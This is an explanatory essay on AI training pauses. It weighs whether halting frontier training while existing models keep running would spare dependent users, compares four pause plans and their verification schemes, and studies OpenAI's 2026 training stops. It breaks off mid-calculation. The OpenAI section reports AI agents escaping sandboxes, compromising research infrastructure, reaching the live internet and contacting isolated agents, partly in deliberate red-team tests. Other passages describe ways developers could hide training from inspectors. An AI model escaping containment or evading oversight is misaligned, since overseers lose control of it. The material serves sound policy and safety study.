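# Whether pausing only the training of new AI models avoids disrupting those who depend on existing ones

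## What a training-only pause would stop and what it would leave running

A training-only pause halts the training of more capable frontier AI models while models already released keep running and stay on sale. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability any developer has reached, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The idea goes back at least to March 2023, when more than 1,000 researchers and technology experts signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for six months, according to an interview in Nautilus, *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. Interest revived in the summer of 2026, when more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies signed a petition urging the US government to back an international framework for slowing development,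 as Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

Businesses, public bodies and armed forces now use existing AI models every day, and an obvious worry is that any halt would cut them off. Supporters of a training-only pause reply that it would not. In *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez (2026) writes that many people who hear "slow down AI" picture someone pulling the plug on ChatGPT, but that companies could stop building anything more powerful tomorrow and the public could keep using today's products as before. Her reply assumes that training a model can be cleanly separated from running it, and that people depend only on the running.

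### How developers make and sell a frontier model

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers build a frontier model in stages. They first collect and clean an immense amount of data. Then, in pretraining, they feed the model, a network of simple processing units, billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio. When the model makes mistakes, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections between the units (the "weights"). Pretraining takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, whose processing capacity the industry calls compute. It produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but is not specialized for any task.

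In post-training, the developer may train the model further on examples from a single field or use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalizes bad ones. Human raters judge some of those outputs, but in mathematics or programming, where an answer is plainly right or wrong, developers can reward correct answers directly. Post-training needs only moderate compute but a lot of human labor.

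A trained model needs more work before it becomes a product. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software. Developers also write "scaffolding", software that lets a model plan, use tools and pursue a goal over many steps. Customers reach the system through an app or an application programming interface, which lets their own programs send requests to the model. Each request triggers inference, the running of a trained model to answer a question or do some work. Some customers also want fine-tuning, a small amount of post-training for their own purposes. For example, a hospital group might have a general model trained further on radiological images. After release, the developer keeps the system current without a second round of pretraining, often by fine-tuning it further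 and connecting it to databases of recent facts.

Peter Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but a cluster of only a few chips can then run a copy. Serving millions of customers takes a great many copies, which compete with research for the same hardware. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) describe a hypothetical developer that uses 64 percent of its compute for research into better models and 19 percent for serving customers. A halt to training would free chips that a developer could use to serve its customers.

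### Where the line falls

By definition, a training-only pause stops the pretraining of more capable models and lets inference on released models continue. Several activities fall between these two, and the phrase "stop training" does not make clear which of them would stop.

| Activity | During a training-only pause | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining a more capable model | Stops | The pause exists for this |
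| Inference for customers | Continues | Users keep what they have |
| Repairs, safety filters, fresh reference data | Continues | Little or no gain in general ability |
| Fine-tuning for one customer | Usually continues | Small in compute, though the method is the same as in general post-training |
| Reinforcement learning that raises general ability | Disputed | It makes an existing model more capable with no new pretraining |
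| New scaffolding, longer reasoning per answer | Disputed | Both raise what a system can do with little or no training |
| Research that makes training cheaper | Disputed | A later model could slip under a limit on compute |

The disputed rows matter more than they would have a few years ago because they now cover more of the progress in AI. According to Bengio and colleagues, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute when models are used, and less from model size alone. Reasoning systems, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, are the clearest case. A freeze on only pretraining would therefore let existing models keep improving, possibly by a lot.

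*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) treats restricting training, restricting post-training and restricting inference as separate capacities that authorities may need. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett discusses a ceiling on the compute that a training run may use, and a small training job for one customer would presumably fall below it. The ceiling would become less effective over time, because the compute needed for a given level of capability is falling, by estimates that range from threefold to sixtyfold a year. Barnett concludes that a restraint lasting more than a few months would likely need some limits on research too.

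A voluntary pause can stop less than this. In November 2026, Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model but continued smaller internal research and development, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

How a rule treats disputed activities such as post-training determines both how much it disrupts and how much it achieves. Supporters therefore cannot claim the low disruption of a loose rule together with the effect of a strict one. If post-training stays legal, customers keep nearly everything, including many upgrades, but the pause stops correspondingly little. If the rule forbids post-training, the pause stops more, but a customer waiting for the developer to train out a persistent fault may have to wait until the pause ends unless there is an exemption.

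### Two ways to depend on a model

A dental practice might use a model to turn the dentist's dictated notes into letters to patients. If the model is shut off, the letters stop that day, but the practice will hardly notice if no better model ever arrives. This is service dependence, meaning reliance on a model continuing to work as it does now.

Suppose a small software firm sells a bookkeeping assistant that still makes enough mistakes to need a human checker. The firm loses money on every subscription and has set its price expecting next year's model to make the checker unnecessary. During a training-only pause, the assistant works as well as before, but the firm may still fail. The firm has upgrade dependence, meaning it relies on better models continuing to arrive.

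A training-only pause protects a dentist who relies on an existing model, because that model keeps running. The dentist would be hurt if the model were withdrawn. *The Law of Stop* (2026) describes a real withdrawal that year, after the US Commerce Department issued an export-control directive suspending access by any foreign national to two Anthropic models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. People sometimes have this sort of event in mind when they imagine a training pause, but no training pause was involved.

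### The argument in steps

The case that a training-only pause spares society most of the disruption runs as follows.

1. The more a society depends on AI, the harder it becomes to halt AI.
2. Most of that dependence is on models that are already running.
3. A training-only pause leaves those models running.
4. So a training-only pause avoids most of the disruption that a full halt would cause.

Step 3 is true by definition, at least if the pause stays training-only. Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favors a halt, gives the fullest support for step 1. His paper describes fifteen ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, including societal dependence. He argues that as AI spreads through the economy, the military and daily life, the most visible harms from restraining it will grow, though he thinks the risks of continuing would probably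 outweigh them. He classes this dependence as difficult to reverse and expects it to worsen other problems on his list, namely the development and release of dangerous models and the political influence of AI companies.

Barnett argues that a restraint regime would ideally permit inference on existing systems, so that people could keep what they use. This would reduce the regime's material and political drawbacks. Fist, Khan and colleagues are more skeptical in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. They are not certain that slowing AI is worth its downsides, but they similarly want any such policy to leave the spread of existing AI as free as possible and ideally to speed it up.

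Barnett would allow inference because he judges that today's models are not catastrophically dangerous. If a developer trained one that was, governments would have to monitor how people run it. They would also need a way to tell from outside whether a data center is training a model or serving customers. If states did not trust that monitoring, Barnett says, they could demand to see every job the chips run or, as a last resort, switch the chips off, which would also end the benefits of inference. Step 3 therefore depends on verification technology that, by Barnett's account, has not advanced beyond prototypes and demonstrations.

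Step 2 is the weak one. In his passage on dependence, Barnett also says that large investments will assume continued progress in capabilities, and he gives the current building of data centers as an example. Those investors have upgrade dependence, and permission to run old models does not give them what they paid for. Nobody has measured how AI dependence divides between the two kinds. The claim that most of it is service dependence is plausible for users, who mostly bought something that works today, but much less plausible for the companies and lenders behind the services.

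Doubters question whether a training-only pause would leave existing services undisturbed. They argue that developers' revenue depends on upgrades, because customers go where the best model is, and that company valuations and the debts behind the data centers are based on expected capabilities that no model yet has. They add that rivals who have not agreed to pause will carry on training.

### Who pauses, and for how long

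The strength of these objections depends on who joins the pause. A unilateral pause binds one company or country while its rivals continue training, and a universal pause binds every developer able to train frontier models.

When a single company pauses, its customers keep their service and can buy the next upgrade from a competitor. The company bears the loss because, according to Rodriguez, every week it holds back gives rivals a chance to release a better model and win over its customers, its investors and the best researchers. A universal pause removes that threat, so developers lose only the new business that better models would have created. But it makes the valuation problem worse. Axios estimates that roughly 40 percent of the stock market now depends on AI. When one developer falls behind, investors can sell its shares and buy a competitor's, but when every developer pauses, they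 have no advancing competitor to switch to.

A country that binds all its own developers to a pause suffers the broad fall in expectations and still faces foreign competitors. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) quotes the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, as a representative critic, which says a unilateral American moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The paper itself uses game theory to argue that, under certain conditions, a moratorium on superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, would be in a state's own interest. Scientific American reports that Anthropic has said a pause would hold only if the leading laboratories took part. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wants AI development slowed, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* he calls stopping or pausing it "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states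 might then build powerful AI first.

The length of a pause matters at least as much, and it matters more to developers than to users. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story carried by WPXI, reports that Amodei called his company's six-week delay substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Claude users would find a six-week delay hard to notice.

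For longer pauses, an economic model in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Li Gan, 2026) combines the two kinds of dependence in one formula. The monthly value of the service customers receive is √(e^(μF) · i · K), where F is the capability of the best model, μ is how strongly quality rises with capability, K is the developer's total compute, and i is the share of that compute that serves customers. The product iK measures how much service customers get. A training-only pause freezes F, but iK can still grow.

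The effect on customers depends on where the freed chips go. In Gan's scenario the developer normally gives 45 percent of its compute to customers, 50 percent to capability research and 5 percent to safety research. One version of the pause sends everything to customers, which immediately raises the monthly value by a factor of √(1/0.45), or about 1.5. Without the pause, quality would have kept rising, slowly at first and then fast. Gan's equations imply that customers would be better off with the pause for about thirteen months and worse off after that, though never worse off than on the day it began. Another version sends the freed compute to safety research. Customers then keep their usual share of compute but miss the improvements, so they are worse off from the start than they would be without a pause.

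These numbers deserve little trust as forecasts. Gan's scenario starts at a future point when AI has fully automated software engineering, and it takes its key values from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. But the scenario does show that a pause can be harmless to customers in its first year and still harm them in its third.

The same group estimates, and Gan accepts, that a leader that stopped would stay ahead of its closest rival for roughly a year. On that estimate, a country could pause alone for some months and still be ahead at the end, but hardly for longer. Many supporters want a much longer pause. Wesley Holliday, a philosopher at Berkeley and co-author of a plan to stop making chips that can train frontier models, described to Nautilus a stop lasting perhaps ten years. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks that very low risk requires many years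 of slowdown. His *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) argues that because the American lead over China is nowhere near that long, the slowdown probably has to be international.

A long pause would therefore very likely have to be universal to happen at all, and that would most hurt people who depend on upgrades. People who depend on existing services might even be better off. Holliday et al.'s Mint article *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* says that engineers can already build chips with one particular model wired in, but that few buyers want hardware tied to a model that will soon be replaced. Such chips would make much more commercial sense if no successor were coming.

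## Four written plans for stopping training while existing models run

Researchers and campaigners have written several plans for a training-only pause, and each uses a different test to separate training from inference. The open letter of March 2023 set the limit at GPT-4. A treaty drafted at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute uses the number of calculations in a training run. The AI Futures Project looks at whom a developer's chips serve, and a group centered on the University of California, Berkeley, would switch the world to chips unsuitable for training. The quality of the test matters to customers because governments would have to back up a weak one with inspections, which would reach people who only run models.

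### The open letter of March 2023

The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that published the letter, asked for a six-month halt to training anything more powerful than GPT-4. It also asked that the pause be "public and verifiable", according to Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems*. GPT-4 and every product built on it could stay on sale.

Nobody could have checked compliance with this limit before a training run. Developers would have had to know whether a model would outperform GPT-4 before spending months training it, and they cannot reliably predict what a new model will be able to do. The letter also provided for no inspectors or penalties.

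No laboratory paused. Critics said at the time that stopping would hamper innovation and give an advantage to whoever continued, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock* (2026). Later in 2023 Anthropic set its own limits and promised to halt work that might be dangerous. It loosened that pledge in early 2026 and said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. By June 2026 it was calling for a system in which governments and developers could decide together to slow down, while conceding that training runs "are far easier to conceal than missile silos". The later plans mostly address that problem.

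### A treaty that counts calculations

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues present the most detailed plan in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They propose that the United States and China lead a coalition, open to all countries, to delay superintelligence until researchers know how to build it safely.

The treaty measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual additions and multiplications a chip performs. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer needs approval and inspectors monitor the run. Below 10²², developers need no permission.

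The ceiling is low enough that nobody could lawfully repeat the training runs for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10²⁴. People could go on using both models.

To enforce the ceiling, governments would locate existing AI chips and track new ones. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Inspectors there would first determine whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones, and would initially need continuous physical access. Scher and colleagues want tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips to take over later, since finer control would allow more use with fewer inspections.

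These rules would affect some existing users immediately. A company that runs an open-weight model on 24 such chips in its own server room would have to move them into a monitored data center, even if it has never trained a model.

Scher and colleagues say their treaty preserves access to current, safe AI, and they make exceptions for specialized uses such as self-driving cars. They admit it would give up beneficial capabilities and the American lead, and impose costs on industry and financial markets. The treaty could last for decades. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short.

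### Compute reserved for customers

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposed a much simpler rule for American companies. Frontier developers would have to use all their compute to run inference for outside customers, and leave any other chips idle. The auditor would only need to check that the customers are real, without classifying the calculations themselves. The group thinks the US government could impose such a pause with little preparation, and regards it as a stopgap until the government has rules under which training can resume.

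Read literally, a simple rule forbids some things that nobody wants to stop, such as a developer using its chips for safety research or for the small amount of training that fixes a fault in a released model. The AI Futures Project would like to let safety research continue during a pause but says this would be complicated, because safety research and capability research are hard to tell apart.

The rule also depends on developers finding enough customers. Larsen and Dean's hypothetical developer uses 19 percent of its compute to serve customers, so it would have more than five times as much to sell. Prices would probably fall, which would benefit customers, but some chips might sit idle because nobody would pay enough to cover their electricity.

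The softer version reserves 70 percent of compute for customers and 25 percent for safety research, leaving 5 percent for making models more capable. To stop companies from passing off capability work as safety work, the government would make them publish the code and results of their safety research, with limited exceptions. A company that cheated would then pay for research that its competitors got for free. The safety share would start at about 5 percent and rise if the arrangement worked. For its forecasts, the group assumes that some of the safety research would improve capabilities as much as spending another 5 percent of compute on them would. Capabilities would therefore improve more slowly, and customers would still get upgrades.

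Both versions let companies keep earning revenue. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, told Semafor that "we're not exactly de-growthers" when discussing its separate plan for a joint American and Chinese pause. The domestic rule has no fixed end date, but if China did not join, the government imposing it would have to monitor Chinese laboratories. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI* estimates that those laboratories are about six to seven months behind.

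### Chips that cannot train

The Berkeley group's "hardwired pause", published as a working paper in October 2026, relies on inference-only chips, which restrict the operations that training needs and specialize in those that inference needs. Training runs a model forward to get an answer, then works backward through the network to find how each weight should change. Inference, which is how a model serves customers, needs only the forward run.

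Governments would stop the production of chips capable of training and allow inference-only chips that run approved models. The old chips would go out of service as the new ones arrived. Holliday's ten-year figure assumes that the United States and China both want the pause and can check on each other. He and his co-author William Fithian told Nautilus that they had studied only that case.

The plan depends on only a few companies being able to make AI chips. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips, ASML in the Netherlands makes all the machines that print them, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory. The paper describes building a secret factory for frontier AI chips as infeasible today.

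In the meantime, governments would have to find and check existing chips that can be used for training. Fithian expects most of them to be easy to trace, because companies report such expensive equipment to the tax authorities. In response to Anthropic's worry about concealment, he estimates that OpenAI needed more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra, its leading model, and argues that work on that scale is very hard to disguise as something else. He is probably right about a run of that size, but smaller runs are easier to hide, and whether they would matter depends on how efficient training becomes.

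In 2025, *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* rated inference-only hardware "medium", meaning it needed significant effort before anyone could use it in practice.

The economist Barry Eichengreen wrote with Fithian and Holliday in Mint that states could "reap the economic benefits of AI inference" during the pause. This is plausible for most customers, but the plan covers only approved models. A company that relies on an unapproved model, such as an old or heavily customized one, would lose its service once the last training-capable chips are gone. If a chip has one model built into its circuits, nobody can adjust the weights later, so the developer could filter the model's answers but could not train out a fault.

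Eichengreen and his co-authors would allow some training in "scientific preserves" under international control, where researchers could use training-capable chips for work they declared openly.

### Where training and inference overlap

The table shows how each of the four plans would treat activities between pretraining and inference. Where a plan has no explicit rule for an activity, the entry follows from the plan's general rule.

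| Activity | 2023 letter | Treaty of Scher and colleagues | 100 percent rule | Hardwired pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning that raises general ability | Stops only if the result beats GPT-4 | Depends on the size of the run and the method | Stops | Becomes impractical as old chips go |
| Fine-tuning for one customer | Continues | Small runs continue | Stops, on a literal reading | Becomes difficult as old chips go |
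| Longer reasoning per answer | Continues | Continues | Continues | Continues |
| Research that makes training cheaper | Continues | Stops | Large experiments stop, human ideas continue | Continues, and may shorten the pause |

Reinforcement learning is the hardest kind of training to separate from running a model. A developer lets the model attempt thousands of problems, many times each, before adjusting the weights to favor the successful attempts. Making the attempts is inference and often takes most of the compute. A chip producing practice answers to mathematics problems does the same work as a chip answering a student's homework question. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, argues that how the growth of inference affects regulation depends on whether companies use it to serve customers or to train models internally.

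A developer could exploit this by producing the attempts on permitted chips and adjusting the weights on a small hidden cluster. The AI Futures Project anticipates a similar trick, in which an outside company buys inference like any other customer, produces and grades the attempts, and sends them back as training data. It would bar developers from buying AI-generated data from outside and from training on their customers' data. Auditors with the access of a trusted employee would check compliance with both rules. The group admits that a company could still generate data before the pause and use it during the pause.

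Extra inference can also replace training. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviews existing rules based on training compute and finds that none imposes obligations on inference. It suggests that a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10²⁴ in a system that reasons longer, answers repeatedly or combines several models. This hundredfold saving is hypothetical, but 10²⁴ is exactly the treaty's ceiling, so a lawful model with plenty of inference might match one that the treaty bans. That would let customers' services keep improving, but it would defeat much of the purpose of the pause.

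Training is also becoming more efficient. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, the low end of Barnett's range. At that rate, a model that takes 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train today, as DeepSeek-R1 did, would fit under the 10²⁴ ceiling after about fifteen months, because log 4 / log 3 ≈ 1.26 years. A model that takes 10²⁶ would fit after a little over four years. The 16-chip limit would weaken too, since one chip could do what 16 do now after about two and a half years. Progress also comes in jumps. By one estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of seven on its own.

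The treaty bans some research as well as large training runs. Scher and colleagues call research bans "controversial and normally a bad idea", but argue that limiting compute alone would let capabilities rise through better algorithms. They would ban research that advances general AI toward superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, few enough for governments to monitor through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. Inspectors would allow only known methods in the medium-sized training runs that the treaty permits, since a new method would be evidence of forbidden research.

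The Berkeley group's plan could start without a research ban because it relies mainly on limiting the number of chips. But Eichengreen and his co-authors say that the pause could last a decade or more "depending on" how fast training becomes more efficient. If researchers remain free to improve efficiency, ten years is optimistic. *Is a pause enforceable*, a summary of *How to Catch a GPU*, suggests that every such policy may have a breakdown point, a size of training run below which governments can no longer enforce it.

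### Checking that chips only run models

Since the same chips can often do both jobs, some inspectors would need technical proof that a data center is only running models. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* sets out what such proof would require with today's algorithms. At least one of three checks would have to work:

- The data center proves that more than 95 percent of its computation, or of its memory, is occupied with declared work.
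- Inspectors wipe the chips' memory every few minutes, so that no hidden training job can build up.
- Inspectors recompute the answers and compare them, leaving less than 0.01 percent of the output in which the operator could hide other data.

To the author's knowledge, nobody had built a demonstration that met any of these standards. The memory wipes could also slow the service, since the chips would presumably have to reload the model and the customer's work after each wipe.

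AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes a low-tech alternative in which American and Chinese inspectors would go inside the frontier companies, with broad physical access and permission to read messages and work logs. The article argues that governments could start this without waiting years for better tools. Inspections fit reinforcement learning well, since people who work in a laboratory will usually know what a computing job is for. Because they depend on access to the laboratory and its staff, they do little about a hidden project elsewhere. Customers would hardly notice the inspectors, though companies that had sent the laboratory confidential documents might object if inspectors could read them.

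### When running a model becomes the danger

A training pause leaves existing services undisturbed only while it is safe to let people run existing models freely. Scher and colleagues identify two kinds of model that would change this: one that could cause a catastrophe merely by running, and one that could automate a substantial part of AI research. Someone with the first kind could do harm without a new training run, and someone with the second would soon need much less compute for one.

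Barnett describes two ways to control inference in that situation. Governments could look for forbidden uses, such as work on biological weapons or AI research, or verify that chips run only approved models. They would also have to monitor small clusters, because even a few chips might run a dangerous model. Many firms and universities that had kept their own hardware would lose independent control of it.

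*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes a search for forbidden uses in which classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) would scan everything that passes through the chips, including customers' prompts, the tools a model uses and its answers. Because inference needs relatively few chips, the method gives high confidence only if nearly all relevant clusters are monitored. The service would keep running, but a law firm could no longer promise its clients that nobody else's software scans their documents, and classifier mistakes would block some legitimate work.

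The AI Futures Project proposes a rule for automated research that would disrupt customers much less. Developers could use only models that had finished training at least, say, nine months earlier for their own AI research, while customers could use newer ones. Auditors would then need to judge only the developer's own use, though a customer could presumably use the newest model for AI research.

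It is unclear how far away these conditions are. In August 2026, Fist and colleagues found empirical support for rapid progress toward fully automated AI research, but were less sure how much such automation would speed up AI progress or how severe the risks would be. If Barnett is right that today's models are not catastrophically dangerous, governments could still choose a pause that leaves inference mostly alone, but they would lose that option once a developer trained a model that was. People who care most about keeping their current services therefore have a reason to prefer an early pause, while the danger that would justify it is still hard to prove.

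### Protected incumbents and a sudden restart

Eichengreen and his co-authors warn that developers of frontier models could become "privileged monopolists" unless regulators stopped them from exploiting their market power. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues creates a similar problem. A company that has already trained a model with 10²⁶ FLOP could keep selling it, but a newcomer could not lawfully train one with more than a hundredth of that. Customers might keep the same service but pay more for it.

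The danger depends on how many good models exist when the pause begins. If five companies have models of similar quality, none can pull ahead, and they have to compete on price and service. Open-weight models also help, because anyone with suitable hardware can offer them. An approval list could remove that protection if regulators approved only the products of a few large companies. Fist and colleagues require that any policy in this area not concentrate power in a small set of companies.

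A pause could also end with a jump in AI capabilities. Chip makers would keep producing chips for inference, and unless those chips were incapable of training, a developer could switch all of them to training the day the pause ended, or a government could do so secretly before then. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines this risk in Plan A, the AI Futures Project's scenario in which the United States and China pause from 2035 to 2040 at the level of top human experts. Even if both sides comply and their capabilities stay equal, compute keeps growing, so each year a secret project could advance beyond the frozen frontier more quickly.

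The time a training run takes is roughly the number of calculations divided by the speed of the available chips. Experts quoted in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* expected in 2025 that the world's AI compute would grow tenfold in two years. If a developer's own compute grew as much during a pause, a run that takes five months at the start would take about two weeks at the end. Real runs speed up less than in proportion to the chips added, but even a much smaller gain would leave other governments little time to react. A reader commenting at AI Impacts points out that many technologies do not jump ahead after a pause, because research is their bottleneck, but that AI may be different if its bottleneck is chips.

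A developer could make the jump larger by using the pause to prepare for it. The 100 percent rule restricts only the chips, so staff could still design better training methods on paper.

The hardwired pause deals with this best. If nearly all chips can only run models, a developer has almost nothing to redirect to training. But governments could not end such a pause quickly, because manufacturers would first have to go back to making training-capable chips. Scher and colleagues considered a similar option, and write that if governments scrapped AI chips and the factories that make them, a country that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using existing models, and they accept a shorter warning time as a result.

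### How a pause would end

People waiting for better models need to know when the pause will end, and most plans are vague about it. Scher and colleagues would lift the treaty when several conditions hold, among them a safety field with a years-long record of success, an expert consensus that its methods work, and strong controls on misuse. These conditions make sense for safety, but a company cannot plan a five-year budget around them because it can't know when they will be met.

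Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, studied exit rules in earlier agreements, including nuclear arms treaties, the Paris climate agreement and the 1922 treaty on warships. None of these agreements sets conditions under which it would end because it had achieved its purpose. Their exit rules mostly cover how a country may leave early.

Finke judges possible conditions for ending a pause by whether they track the real risk, whether everyone can see that they have been met, how much freedom they leave to governments, and whether they have worked before. A fixed end date is easy to verify and has precedent, but it tracks risk poorly because it can arrive before the safety research is done. Developers who expect no renewal can spend the last years preparing to train, and lobbyists know when to apply pressure. An expert council might judge the risk better, but governments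 could distrust it or weigh the risks differently. A run of years without AI accidents would be weak evidence that new models are safe, because the models in use would be the old ones.

He recommends a combination in which the agreement would run for five years while a new organization wrote the conditions for relaxing it. If the members could not agree on the conditions by the end of that term, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it lapse. When the conditions were met, the members would raise the compute limit in steps, so that upgrades would return gradually. A member could withdraw earlier because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice.

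Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data center took roughly that long, so members would have time to respond if a country outside the agreement began to build one. He thinks the clause would be unnecessary if no such country existed, and notes that withdrawal clauses have caused trouble before. In 2002 the United States used one to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had limited missile defenses since 1972.

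Finke assumes a ceiling on compute but says it would not stop progress on its own, because data and algorithms would keep improving. If the threefold yearly gain in efficiency continued, a training run at the ceiling in the fifth year would match one using 3⁵, or 243, times as much compute at today's efficiency. A pause with a ceiling and no research limits would therefore let many customers have better models long before it expired. If governments added the research limits, customers would have to wait the full five or seven years for better models, unless a member gave its four months' notice first.

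## OpenAI's training stops of August and September 2026

OpenAI halted parts of its frontier training twice in the summer and early autumn of 2026, and both times it kept selling its existing models. No government ordered the pauses, no rival joined them, and they lasted only weeks. They still show which work a large developer stopped, which it continued, and how much its customers noticed.

*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company had never before paused any AI development over safety. It paused training after AI agents in testing or training broke out of restricted environments and reached outside systems, and after early evidence that its next model, Astra, was dangerously good at hacking.

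### The sequence

OpenAI's posts give no first or last day for the two-week pause, so its place in the table is approximate.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI stopped or held back | What OpenAI kept running or restarted |
|---|---|---|
| July 20 | The container service for training; tool-using inference in research clusters | Customer products; soon afterwards, some research under tighter controls |
| Late July to early August | Reinforcement learning on the newest models meant for release, for two weeks | Security tests and other research |
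| August 7 | Astra work outside high-security research environments | Reinforcement learning on other models |
| August 18 | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run and many Astra jobs, all still on hold | Smaller training runs and evaluations |
| August 28 | Some smaller experimental runs, still on hold | The largest run |
| September 3 | No new stop | First release of GPT-6 Astra |
| September 20 | Training, evaluation and tool-using inference for its most capable models | Apparently all customer service |
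| October 1 | Live internet access during frontier training | Reinforcement learning and internal inference |

On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the container service it used for training, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). A container is a sealed software environment in which a model can run code without reaching the rest of the system. In reinforcement learning on programming, the model has to run its code before the attempt can be graded, so most of this training stops without containers. Pretraining does not need them. OpenAI soon restored the service with heavy restrictions, but compute for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams rebuilt their work to comply.

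According to OpenAI's August 18 announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company also stopped inference in its research clusters wherever a frontier model could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. Engineers then reviewed each affected job to decide whether it could safely resume.

The two-week pause was narrow, covering reinforcement learning on the latest models that OpenAI meant to release. The company's posts mention no halt to pretraining in those weeks, so pretraining apparently continued, although every definition of a training-only pause would stop it. Some of those definitions would allow the reinforcement learning that OpenAI paused.

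The restrictions of August 7 applied only to Astra. OpenAI had found preliminary evidence that the model might reach the "Critical" level of its Preparedness Framework, the company's internal rules for dangerous capabilities. A model at that level can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems, and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Forlini reports that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development at this threshold to work on safeguards. A White House official told Axios (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026) that the company had voluntarily informed the administration that it planned to delay the release.

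The two weeks were over by August 18, but many Astra jobs were still waiting to move to the new, more secure environments, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work first. The largest run restarted on August 28, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), and OpenAI began releasing the model to selected customers six days later.

The September stop was much broader. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI abandoned training the model that had got out, and paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with inference in which those models used tools. Taken literally, this included pretraining. The pause was the closest OpenAI came in 2026 to the halt that campaigners want, although it also stopped some inference, which they don't ask for.

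### How the September pause ended

OpenAI ended the pause on October 1, after 11 days, and announced this on October 23. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as having resumed "reinforcement learning (RL) training and internal inference of our frontier models".

OpenAI used the time to attack its own systems, having teams of AI agents try to break out of the restricted research environments. The agents escaped sandboxes (sealed test environments), moved between systems, reached the live internet and found ways to communicate with agents they were supposed to be isolated from. After the July incident, OpenAI had cut most connections between its training systems and the internet but kept a few for measurement, logging and authentication services. The agents found flaws in nearly all of these services, according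 to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI fixed what they found and decided to train frontier models without live internet access until it trusts its safeguards.

One of the flaws was in Brotli, a data compression tool that many web servers use. Brotli's developers had fixed the error in the source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had not released a new version. They released one after OpenAI told them about the flaw, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pause thus benefited website operators who had never bought anything from OpenAI.

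Business Standard reports that the search took a "vast amount of computing power". It also required inference by capable agents with tools, which is close to what OpenAI had just suspended. The September pause therefore presumably never stopped all tool-using inference, even inside the company. Any pause meant to buy time for security work will need a similar exception.

OpenAI could end the pause quickly because it set the conditions and judged whether it had met them. Under a treaty, other governments would have to agree to end a pause, and they would want to see the evidence first.

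### Where the idle chips went

OpenAI published a small piece of evidence on whether a developer would turn its idle chips over to customers, and it suggests not.

In the week after August 7, the compute that OpenAI allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2 percent, which made up about 85 percent of the loss. These figures imply the size of the two groups. If Astra-class models had *A* units of compute before the change and the other models had *B*, then

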